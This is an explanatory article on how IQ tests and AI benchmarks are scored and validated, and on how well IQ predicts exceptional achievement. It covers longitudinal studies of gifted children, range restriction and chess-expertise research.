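# What IQ Scores and AI Benchmarks Can and Cannot Show About Expertise, Experience and Understanding

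## What do IQ scores and AI benchmarks measure, and what are they said to miss?

IQ tests and AI benchmarks both use a fixed set of tasks and turn the marked answers into a number that people read as ability. IQ tests are for humans, and benchmarks are for AI models, mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Critics of both say the number leaves out what produces major insights: knowledge built up over years in a field, tendencies such as curiosity and persistence, and a grasp of why an answer is right. Because an IQ of 77 and a benchmark score of 77% have almost nothing in common, judging that criticism requires some knowledge of how each number is calculated.

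### How an IQ score is made

IQ is called a quotient because early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. The name has stayed, although modern testers compare people with each other instead.

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5), is one IQ test. The publisher's brochure, Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5*, lists twenty short subtests covering verbal comprehension, visual-spatial skill, reasoning with new material, working memory and processing speed. Seven of them, which take about 45 minutes in total, produce the IQ score. In these seven, the test taker defines words, explains what two things have in common, rebuilds a pattern with blocks, finds the rule behind a grid of abstract shapes, works out which weights balance a scale, puts spoken digits in order, and converts numbers into symbols under a time limit.

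Raw scores on these tasks can be interpreted only by comparing them with other people's scores. So Pearson tested a sample of people in 2023 and 2024, matched to the US census on five demographic variables. Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025) gives the sample size as 2,020. The examiner looks up how each raw score compares with those of people of the same age, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

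Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) is a sample report that shows how a 70-year-old woman's test is scored. Her IQ is 111, which is 11/15, or about 0.73, of a standard deviation above the mean and higher than roughly 77% of her age group. She earned 31 points for building block patterns, which is slightly above average for her age (a scaled score of 11, where 10 is average). Compared with people aged 20 to 34, the same 31 points give a scaled score of only 8. Her vocabulary score rises from 15 against her own age group to 16 against the younger one. An IQ shows where a person ranks in a comparison group, so it can change with the group, and a score of 111 does not mean 11% more ability than average.

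### The general factor, and two kinds of ability

IQ tests combine scores on tasks as different as block patterns and word definitions because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe John Carroll's later re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. Every study showed the same positive correlations, and in each a single statistical dimension accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. Psychologists call that dimension the general factor, or *g*. It does not depend much on the choice of tests, so if a large group takes two different batteries, the two versions of *g* rank people in much the same order.

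Researchers don't know what *g* is. Most treat it as a real mental attribute that causes people's scores to rise and fall together. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out the alternative, that *g* is a consequence of the scores, just as a share index summarizes prices without moving them. Beyond the 40% that *g* accounts for, differences in scores come from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, measurement error, and whether the test taker was having a good day. Deary and colleagues, who defend the tests, write that *g* is "far from being all that matters."

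Psychologists also split ability into two broad kinds. *Fluid* ability is skill at solving new problems. *Crystallised* ability is what a person has learned, which testers gauge with vocabulary and general knowledge. The two change differently with age. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 adults from the WAIS-5 sample, adjusting for education, and found that fluid reasoning was highest at ages 20 to 24 and verbal ability at 45 to 54. Because the study compared different people at one moment, some of the gap may reflect differences between generations. The different effects of age on the two abilities explain why the 70-year-old's vocabulary held up against the young while her block-building did not.

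Part of an IQ score depends on accumulated knowledge, so critics overstate things if they say the tests leave it out altogether. But it is the kind of knowledge any adult might pick up, and no subtest covers what a transplant surgeon or a number theorist has learned in twenty years of work.

### How a benchmark score is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

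A benchmark score is usually the share of questions the model got right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a popular public leaderboard where each score is an average accuracy between 0 and 1. On its multiple-choice tasks, the software takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so every question gets an answer. Blind guessing would get 50% of two-option questions right, but only about 5% of questions with nineteen options.

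AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the 2,020 people. A score of 77% means that the model answered 77% of the questions correctly, but it does not show whether most people would have scored 95% or 5%. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of benchmark papers compared models with any human baseline. The essay *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that scores are close to uninterpretable without a representative spread of human results.

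That seems too strong as a general rule. A driving examiner doesn't need a population sample, because the candidate does in the test what drivers do on the road. Likewise, the share of tasks passed is meaningful when the tasks are the ones people care about. But fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. For the rest, the score is a percentage of tasks chosen to stand in for something else.

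Models that score about the same on one benchmark can score very differently on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three models from 2025 on two tests. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On a task from ProofGrid, the paper's own benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 49%. ProofGrid consists of proofs in bare symbolic logic, where remembered facts are little help, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou present it as a test of fluid ability and say that most other benchmarks let models rely on crystallised knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini, reported to score 99.5% on a 2025 school mathematics contest, consistently ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid.

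### Putting questions and test takers on one scale

A plain percentage treats all questions alike, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A question that nearly every model passes counts for as much as one that separates the strong from the weak. Test designers have a standard remedy, the item response model, a statistical formula that gives the chance that a particular test taker passes a particular question:

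P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the formula uses only the difference between them. When they are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of success is one half. If a = 1 and ability is one unit above difficulty, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the chance is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. With the same difference, the chance is about 0.95 when a = 3 but only about 0.55 when a = 0.2. A question with such low discrimination is nearly useless for telling test takers apart.

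Analysts can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that make the pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. This method assumes that the questions measure a single ability and that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one question doesn't predict success on another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that one of their tasks strains both assumptions, because many of its problems share a hidden structure and a model that can solve one tends to solve the rest. Their estimates for individual questions are also noisy because they had only 24 models and hundreds of questions, whereas human testing usually involves far more people than questions.

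The formula changes model rankings only modestly. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted it to 29 models' answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and the resulting ability ranking correlated at 0.857 with the ranking by plain accuracy. The formula is more useful for comparing models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions and placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They set the scale's zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, for convenience, and they acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do.

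Calling θ "ability" is a choice, though. The mathematics finds the number that best accounts for a pattern of right and wrong answers, and it would do the same for a test of trivia or test-taking tricks. Justifying the label requires evidence beyond the answers themselves.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. IQ tests are very reliable. Winter and colleagues give reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.97 for the WAIS-5's main index scores, where 1 would be perfect. The standard error in Pearson's specimen report is 3 IQ points, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.96, since the standard error is 15 × √(1 − reliability). Scores are also stable over a lifetime. Deary and colleagues report correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between intelligence at age 11 and at about 80. Benchmark builders have been less careful about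 reliability. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so for most of them a reader cannot tell whether a one-point lead would appear again in a second run.

A test can give consistent results without measuring what it is meant to measure. An adult's shoe size will be the same this week and next month, but it is worthless as a test of mathematical skill. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can likewise produce repeatable scores while its questions cover too little of the quality they are supposed to measure.

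Psychologists call that quality the *construct*. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as reasoning or anxiety. *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, and *predictive validity* is how well the score predicts a later outcome that matters. Theorists still disagree about what validity is, but these working definitions go back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), whose main example is still the clearest.

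Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation fully describes how well the scores predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation and make the ambition interpretation hard to believe, although no single result settles the question.

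A score can also predict an outcome without being interpreted as a measure of any construct. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may still use a block test that predicts something the employer does care about. Shoe size would predict mathematics marks rather well across a whole primary school, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, though it would be useless among adults.

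### Four complaints that are easy to run together

The criticism of IQ scores and benchmarks is really a bundle of four claims.

The *prediction claim* is that scores forecast major insights poorly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies a version of it to machines, arguing that an AI is much more likely than a human to excel on an IQ test and then fail to repeat the performance in real settings. Researchers have already built programs specifically to solve IQ-test problems. Bean, Hafner and colleagues similarly complain in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that benchmark scores keep rising while real-world applications lag behind. The prediction claim is the easiest of the four to check, at least in principle, because researchers can collect scores and compare them with later achievements.

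The *omission claim* is that scores leave out causes of achievement. One is experience, meaning what people learn by acting in a field and seeing the results. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Another cause is propensity, which is what someone tends to do when they have several options, as opposed to capability, which is what they can do when they try. An IQ examiner watches a person work for about an hour on problems somebody else picked, so the examiner cannot see which problems the person would choose or whether they would still be working on them years later. The psychologist W. Joel Schneider says in Scientific American's *What Do IQ Tests Test?* that in everyday speech "intelligence" includes creativity, experience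 and wisdom as well as logic.

According to the *process claim*, a score does not show how the test taker reached an answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of asking a model whether a network of points can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match. The model can work through the network, or it can spot a loop with an odd number of points and recall the theorem that such a loop makes the colouring impossible. It earns the mark either way, and also if it reasons badly but happens to be right.

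The *goal claim* is that people want understanding from solved problems, and that solving them, which is what scores count, is only a stand-in for it. Understanding here means grasping why something holds, which a person shows by explaining it, adapting it and using it in new cases. For example, mathematicians already suspected that Fermat's Last Theorem was true before Andrew Wiles's proof was published in 1995. Besides certainty, the proof gave them an explanation, a connection to elliptic curves and modular forms, and powerful new techniques. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* describes a workshop whose organizers want benchmarks that test understanding, because current ones check only whether the answer is right. An obvious reply is that answers are often worth having for their own sake, as when a patient wants a drug that works, whether or not anyone can explain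 it.

Evidence about one of these claims bears on the others less than people assume. Suppose a test taken at twenty predicted without error who would make a major discovery by fifty. That would refute the prediction claim but not the process claim, because the scores wouldn't show whether the discoverers had worked by analogy, by exhaustive search or by noticing an accident in the laboratory. The omission claim might also still be true. For example, if persistence leads to discoveries and high scorers happen to be persistent, the test could predict discoveries without measuring persistence. A test could also measure every relevant trait a person has and still predict badly, because discoveries depend on luck, money and which problems are ready to be solved. And a machine whose scores had correctly predicted its success, and which printed every step of its reasoning, could still give mathematicians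 a flawless proof that didn't help them understand why the theorem is true.

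## How well do IQ scores predict exceptional achievement?

To check whether IQ scores predict exceptional achievement, researchers have to test children, wait several decades, and then record what they achieved. Two large American studies have done this. One, which is still running, provides the best evidence that scores predict achievement. Critics of IQ tests prefer to cite the other, because its researchers turned away two boys who later won Nobel prizes.

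### Thirteen-year-olds and a college entrance test

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and it has followed more than 5,000 people. Most of them joined after taking the SAT at about 12 or 13, according to Wai and Brown's *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021). The SAT tests mathematical and verbal reasoning, and American students normally take it at 17 or 18, when they apply to college. Nearly all very able children get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, so those tests can't tell them apart, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores.

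The SAT isn't sold as an IQ test, but Lubinski and Benbow, who lead the study, regard the sum of its two scores as an excellent measure of general intelligence among above-average students (*Intellectual Precocity*, 2021). For their main analysis, they divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability, into quarters by SAT score at age 13. The bottom quarter averaged 858 and the top quarter 1,231. More than 25 years later, the researchers checked which participants had done things that few people do, such as earning a doctorate (under 2% of Americans) or holding a patent (about 1%).

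Lubinski and Kell (2018) report in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students with Intellectual Gifts* that the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter on every outcome. The odds ratios, which divide the top quarter's odds of an outcome by the bottom quarter's, were 4.97 for publishing in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 4.55 for literary publications, 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents, and 2.31 for an income in the national top 5%. If 5% of the bottom quarter held a patent, for example, an odds ratio of 3.01 would mean that about 14% of the top quarter did. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population.

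*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tested whether high scorers achieve more simply because they get more education. It compared 1,586 participants only with others who had the same highest degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with a patent or a scientific publication still rose with the mathematics score at 13. A peer reviewer suggested that teachers might have seen the scores and given the best scorers extra help, which got them into better universities. So the researchers compared the 240 participants who had attended a top-15 graduate school with each other, and did the same for 766 who had attended other graduate schools. Early scores made a difference in both groups.

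A separate follow-up covers 320 participants who were in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they turned 13, and a parallel study at Duke University covers another 259. By their late thirties, 44% of the first group and 37% of the second had doctorates, 15% and 9% had patents, and 7.5% and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Those rates are far higher than the general population's, but most participants in both groups had neither a patent nor tenure at such a university.

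In one of the study's papers, however, 95% of the participants had some form of accelerated schooling, according to an objection from the writer Erik Hoel that a reader relayed in a comment under Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. That probably explains part of the gap between the participants and the public. Wai and Brown describe an analysis in which participants who had more science and mathematics opportunities before college later had more science doctorates, patents and publications, even after the researchers partly adjusted for mathematical ability. Acceleration explains the gap between the top and bottom quarters less well, since both belonged to the gifted group. The top quarter would have to have received much more acceleration or gained more from it, and no one randomly assigned schooling to test this.

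A bigger limitation is that the study counts journal articles and patents, which fall far short of major insights. Most scientists with doctorates have published something. The table of percentages also ignores quantity, so a Duke participant with 43 patents counts the same as someone with one. The researchers had little choice, because a few thousand people will produce enough achievements to analyse only if those achievements are fairly common. The study shows that early scores predict a productive career in research or invention, but it doesn't establish how well they predict the rare work that changes a field.

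A single total score also leaves out some of what the tests can measure. One group of 563 participants had also taken tests of spatial ability, which is skill at picturing and turning shapes in the mind. By age 48, 160 of them had a publication or a patent. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work they had produced, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. People with patents had been stronger spatially than verbally, while those who published in the humanities and social sciences had shown the opposite pattern. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) write in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that, in general, the level of ability predicts how much people achieve and the mix of abilities predicts in which field. Lubinski and Benbow think the 18% supports the psychologist Howard Gardner's remark that spatial skill determines how far someone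 will go in science, but that claim is too strong to rest on a figure that leaves 82% of the variation unexplained.

### The boys Terman turned away

The older study began in 1921, when the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman set out to use IQ tests to find gifted children and follow them through life. He ended up with 1,528. Scientific American's *The Science of Genius* puts his threshold for genius at a score above 140, roughly the top 1% on the tests of the time. Many did well as adults, but none won a Nobel prize. According to a feature in Nature (2016), few became esteemed scientists, to Terman's chagrin.

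Two children whom Lewis Terman rejected from his study of high-IQ children later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. William Shockley, whose IQ of 129 was too low for the study, shared the prize for inventing the transistor. Luis Alvarez, who was about ten when he took the test, also scored too low. He had a doctorate by 25 and later won the prize. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* presents the two rejections as evidence against the tests, and adds that intelligence did not decide which of the children Terman accepted went on to succeed.

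Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, asked how surprising the two misses are. They repeatedly simulated Terman's search with 168,000 candidates, tests as reliable as his, and a link between IQ and winning a Nobel prize. In the simulations, Terman was unlikely to pick a future winner, because there were hardly any to find and the high cut-off excluded most of the people who might have become one. No practical change to his method would have solved the problem.

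Warne and colleagues conclude that the misses are not a fatal flaw of intelligence testing. That seems right, since even a test strongly linked to achievement would probably have missed the two boys. But IQ tests are still a poor way to identify future Nobel winners, though the reason is mostly arithmetic. Warne and colleagues say that predicting eminence takes a variety of measures, including some that are not cognitive.

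### The average IQ of a one-in-10,000 achiever

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler model than theirs. In this model, IQ and lifetime achievement both follow bell curves, and the relationship between them is equally strong at every level (a bivariate normal model). A correlation of 0.3 then means that people one standard deviation above average in achievement are, on average, 0.3 of a standard deviation above average in IQ.

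On a bell curve, the top one in 10,000 achievers are at least 3.72 standard deviations above the mean in achievement, and their average is 3.96 above it. If the correlation between IQ and achievement is 0.3, their average IQ is 0.3 × 3.96, or 1.19, standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so their average IQ is about 118. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 130.

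| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ of one-in-10,000 achievers | 118 | 130 |
| Share of these achievers with an IQ in the top 1% | 12% | 35% |
| Share of these achievers with an IQ below 100 | 11% | 1% |
| Chance that a person with a top-1% IQ is one of these achievers | 1 in 850 | 1 in 290 |

A group selected for being extreme on one measure is less extreme on any other measure that correlates imperfectly with the first, so the best achievers and the best test takers are usually different people. If test scores and achievement had a correlation of 0.3, a search that accepted only the top 1% of scorers would miss 88% of future achievers. At a correlation of 0.5, it would miss 65%. If exactly two future achievers were among the candidates, the search would miss both about 78% of the time at the lower correlation and 43% at the higher one.

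So Shockley's 129 isn't strange. It is almost exactly average for a one-in-10,000 achiever if the correlation is 0.5, and well above average if it is 0.3. At the lower correlation, the physicist Richard Feynman's school IQ of 124 needs no special explanation either, unless success in physics depends much more on whatever IQ tests measure than achievement in general does. Slate Star Codex's *Against Individual IQ Worries* argues instead that the test must have been off by at least 30 points, because nobody would expect so low a score from a Nobel winner. School tests can certainly be wrong, and this one may have neglected mathematics.

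The model is crude. A few people produce a large share of the work, and nobody knows whether achievement is as strongly related to IQ at the very top as it is in the middle. The model's results also depend heavily on the correlation between IQ and achievement, and there is no good direct estimate of it for Nobel-level work. The largest body of evidence on what mental tests predict comes from ordinary jobs.

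### Why the estimate for job performance fell

For about two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter of 85 years of research. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined this kind of evidence and estimated the correlation at 0.31. The two figures differ mainly because of a statistical correction for *range restriction*.

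Range restriction is what happens to a correlation when everyone in the sample has similar scores. Height helps in basketball, but in a team whose players are all within a few centimetres of two metres, the tallest player often isn't the best. When the selection is on the test score itself, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the whole population and u is the group's spread of scores as a fraction of the population's. Take a correlation of 0.5 and a group whose spread is 40% of the population's, which means a standard deviation of 6 IQ points instead of 15. The top line is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The bottom line is √(1 − 0.25 + 0.04) = √0.79, or about 0.89. The correlation in the group is therefore only about 0.22, although the test is exactly as informative about each person as before. Such groups are common. On a bell curve, the top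 tenth of scorers have about this spread.

Employers face the same problem because they can observe the performance only of people they have hired. If a company hires its best-scoring applicants, the correlation between scores and performance among its staff will understate how useful the test was for choosing between applicants. Reviewers therefore apply the formula in reverse, which converts the 0.22 to 0.5.

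To make this correction, reviewers need to know u, but most studies don't report it. Reviewers usually collected the values from studies that did and applied them to the rest. Sackett and colleagues found that this often led to substantial overcorrection. In many studies, the people tested are current employees who were hired on other grounds, so their range of scores is close to that of applicants. Suppose the real value of u in such a study is 0.9. The observed correlation of 0.22 should then be corrected to about 0.25, but a reviewer who assumes that u is 0.4 will report 0.5. Actual corrections were less drastic than in this hypothetical example, but they went wrong in the same way. Sackett and colleagues recommend not correcting the results of studies of current employees unless there is credible evidence of how restricted their scores are.

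Other personnel psychologists call the downward revision premature, arguing that it leaves out some necessary corrections and doesn't account for how complex the jobs are. Sackett and colleagues conclude that hiring procedures such as these tests remain useful, but that their correlations with performance are considerably lower than people had thought. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, may have replaced mental ability as the best predictor.

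Correlations with mental ability are even lower for creative achievement than for job performance. Wai and Brown report a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that found a correlation of 0.16 between mental ability and creative achievement, or 0.21 after correction for unreliable measurement. For scientific achievement alone, the uncorrected correlation was 0.19. In the simple model, a correlation of 0.2 would put the average IQ of one-in-10,000 achievers at about 112.

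That may be too pessimistic. The meta-analysis left out studies of gifted students, and most of its evidence comes from one questionnaire on which people report their own creative accomplishments. The scores of someone who has sold a few paintings and someone who has founded a branch of chemistry both depend on which accomplishments the form lists. Wai and Brown also note that correlations of this size count as moderate to large in research on differences between people. The correlation between IQ and major insights is plausibly between about 0.2 and perhaps 0.5, but the evidence doesn't show where in that range it falls.

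### Does IQ stop mattering above 120?

Many people who accept that IQ matters believe it stops mattering above a certain score, usually given as 120. The best-known early proponent of this *threshold hypothesis* was the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Wai and Brown remark that the idea is attractive because it implies that a great many people are clever enough to do highly creative work.

Some studies have found a threshold, but Wai and Brown point out that several of them used fairly small samples and that the score at which the supposed threshold appears varies from study to study. Several larger studies and reviews found no threshold, and Guilford found none when he looked for one in his own data.

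The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is strong evidence that extra ability still makes a difference above an IQ of 120. The whole group was above that level, yet the careers of its top and bottom quarters differed. Lubinski and Benbow say that the belief in a threshold has survived because of poor research design. They say that to see differences among very able people, a study needs a test hard enough to separate them, a large sample, a range of rare achievements to count, and enough years for people to develop expertise and use it.

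Range restriction means that studies of high scorers need larger samples. In a random sample from the whole population, about 30 people give a study an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Among the top tenth of scorers, the same relationship appears as a correlation of about 0.22, and the study needs around 150 people. A researcher who tests 50 people above IQ 120, finds no statistically significant correlation and concludes that IQ stops mattering beyond that point may have tested too few people. Range restriction may also explain why intelligence did not appear to decide which of Terman's chosen children succeeded, since he had selected them for having nearly the same score.

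A more careful version of the hypothesis says that a certain level of ability is necessary for creative achievement but does not guarantee it. Wai and Brown cite research in which people with below-average reasoning scores in childhood seldom had notable creative achievements later, and many high scorers had none either. But the simple model produces the same pattern without a threshold. If IQ and achievement have a correlation of 0.5, only 1% of people with one-in-10,000 achievements have an IQ below 100, and nearly all people with very high IQs achieve nothing so rare. The scarcity of low scorers among high achievers is therefore weak evidence that a minimum level of ability is strictly necessary.

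A minimum score for exceptional achievement in science could exist because of university admissions rather than because the work requires it. Universities select students partly on tests, and someone who can't get into a good graduate programme may never work in a laboratory. Wai and Brown report that roughly 60% to 80% of the scientists and thinkers on *Time* magazine's yearly lists of influential people had attended highly selective institutions, many of which take students with average scores in about the top 1%. Those scientists may have needed high ability to do the work, to be admitted, or both.

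The evidence against a threshold is easy to overstate. Lubinski and Kell write that "more ability is better", and this is true of the outcomes they count. But although achievement keeps rising with ability within the top 1%, it may rise less steeply than it does lower down, and comparing quarters of one gifted group can't show whether it does. The absence of a threshold also doesn't mean the correlation is strong. An extra ten points can improve a person's chances at every level of IQ while other things, including personality, make a bigger difference to their career.

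### What a score says about one person

Suppose a woman has an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean. If IQ and achievement have a correlation of 0.3, the best guess for her achievement is 0.6 of a standard deviation above average. The uncertainty around that guess is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of what it would be without the test. Roughly a quarter of people with her score would achieve less than the average person. At a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty is still 87% of the original, and about one in eight would fall below average.

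These figures assume that the score is accurate and stable. Extreme childhood scores are neither, because children who score very high on one day have usually had some luck, and because children develop at different speeds. *Genius Revisited Revisited* estimates that former pupils of a New York elementary school for gifted children, whose average IQ had been 157, would have averaged about 133 as adults. A correlation of 0.58 between childhood and adult scores is enough to produce that drop, since 100 + 0.58 × 57 is 133. The school had produced no Nobel winners, which is unsurprising given the lower adult average and the rarity of the prize.

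Slate Star Codex, whose author generally defends IQ research, compares a low score to a poor childhood. Parents' social and economic status correlates with their children's at about 0.2 to 0.3. IQ correlates about as strongly with a person's own status, and with skill at chess. Sociologists should take a correlation of that size seriously, but it doesn't mean that a child from a poor family has no reason to try.

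IQ scores can be valuable to an institution choosing many people, even though they are nearly useless for predicting whether any one person will become an exceptional achiever. A university that admitted 10,000 students at random could expect one of them to become a one-in-10,000 achiever. If it admitted 10,000 people from the top 1% of scorers, the model predicts about 12 such achievers at a correlation of 0.3 and about 35 at 0.5, a large improvement for the cost of testing. But the university could not tell in advance which students they would be, and most of the country's future achievers would be among the people it had turned down.

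## What do experts know that an ability test does not measure?

A university can't pick out its future high achievers from test scores, partly because the students haven't yet learned most of what they will need. Much of the research on what people learn as they become experts has studied chess players. Chess ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, are an unusually exact measure of expertise. Chess also appears to be pure reasoning, so if an ability test could measure expertise in any field, it should be able to in chess.

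### What a chess master sees

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move. Both groups considered about as many moves, but the weaker players spent much of their time on bad ones. He also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested how well a master, a good club player and a beginner could remember a chess board after seeing it for five seconds. When the board came from the middle of a real game and held about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 in the right place at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's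 memory was ordinary except for chess, so a general memory test, such as putting spoken digits in order, would probably not have picked the master out. Recognizing a game also made little difference to the master's recall. In a later set of nine positions, the master recognized four and recalled 83% of the pieces in those, against 79% in the other five.

Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembers *chunks*, familiar groups of items that a person remembers as single units. Most people can't repeat twenty random letters after a single look, but they can repeat a short sentence of twenty letters because they remember the words. To find the chunks, the researchers timed the players. The master would put down a few pieces in quick succession, pause for two seconds or more, and then put down a few others. Pieces from the same burst tended to stand side by side, defend each other and share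 a colour, while pieces on either side of a long pause were related little more often than random pairs. Most of the master's chunks were stock arrangements that any serious player has seen hundreds of times, such as a chain of pawns or a king protected in a corner.

Researchers later estimated that a master knows roughly 50,000 of these patterns, though the calculation allowed anything from 10,000 to 100,000. According to the theory, recognizing a pattern also brings to mind the moves that usually suit it, which would explain why masters spend so little time considering bad moves.

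In the 1973 experiment, the master recalled more chunks than weaker players as well as bigger ones, which conflicted with the idea that everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, suspected that the experiment's design was responsible. Its only master was out of practice, and because players picked up real pieces, it could not record a chunk bigger than a handful. Gobet and Simon tested 26 players on a computer instead. The five masters recalled 92% of the pieces in real positions, and their largest chunk was typically about 17 pieces, compared with five for the master in 1973. The number of chunks now differed little between masters and the weakest group. Gobet and Simon concluded that frequently seen patterns grow into *templates*, outlines of a whole type of position with gaps that a player can fill with new details in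 seconds.

Textbooks also overstated the finding about random boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in all but the 1973 study. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 500 tries. The advantage is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher recall about five more pieces from a real board but only one more from a random board. Gobet and Simon think that a few familiar patterns appear by accident even when the pieces are scattered, and that masters notice them because they know more patterns. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled studies of games, music, programming, sport and other fields and found a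 similar advantage. The correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after they allowed for weak results that probably went unpublished.

Mathematicians show the same pattern as chess players. Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, compared 115 mathematicians with 109 people of similar age and education. The mathematicians had better short-term memory for mathematical material when it was arranged meaningfully. They also did better on tests of mathematical creativity, but the two groups did equally well on tests of general creativity.

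### How much of it is practice?

The best-known account of how people build up this knowledge comes from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. In 1993, he and two colleagues attributed expert performance to *deliberate practice*, which they described as activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance" (quoted in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*). A pianist is practising deliberately when working on one difficult bar for half an hour, but not when playing old favourites for friends.

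Ericsson and colleagues studied 30 violin students in West Berlin. Ten were good enough to have a chance of becoming international soloists, ten were merely good, and ten were training to be music teachers. The students estimated how many hours they had practised alone by the age of 18, and the groups averaged 7,410, 5,301 and 3,420 hours respectively. The researchers concluded that practice largely accounts for differences in performance even among the elite, and they rejected any important role for innate ability apart from height and body size in some sports. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* later popularized the idea as the "10,000-hour rule."

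Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the claim in 2014 by pooling 88 studies (Association for Psychological Science, *Becoming an Expert Takes More Than Practice*). *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) restates their finding that practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so 26% means a correlation of about 0.51. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

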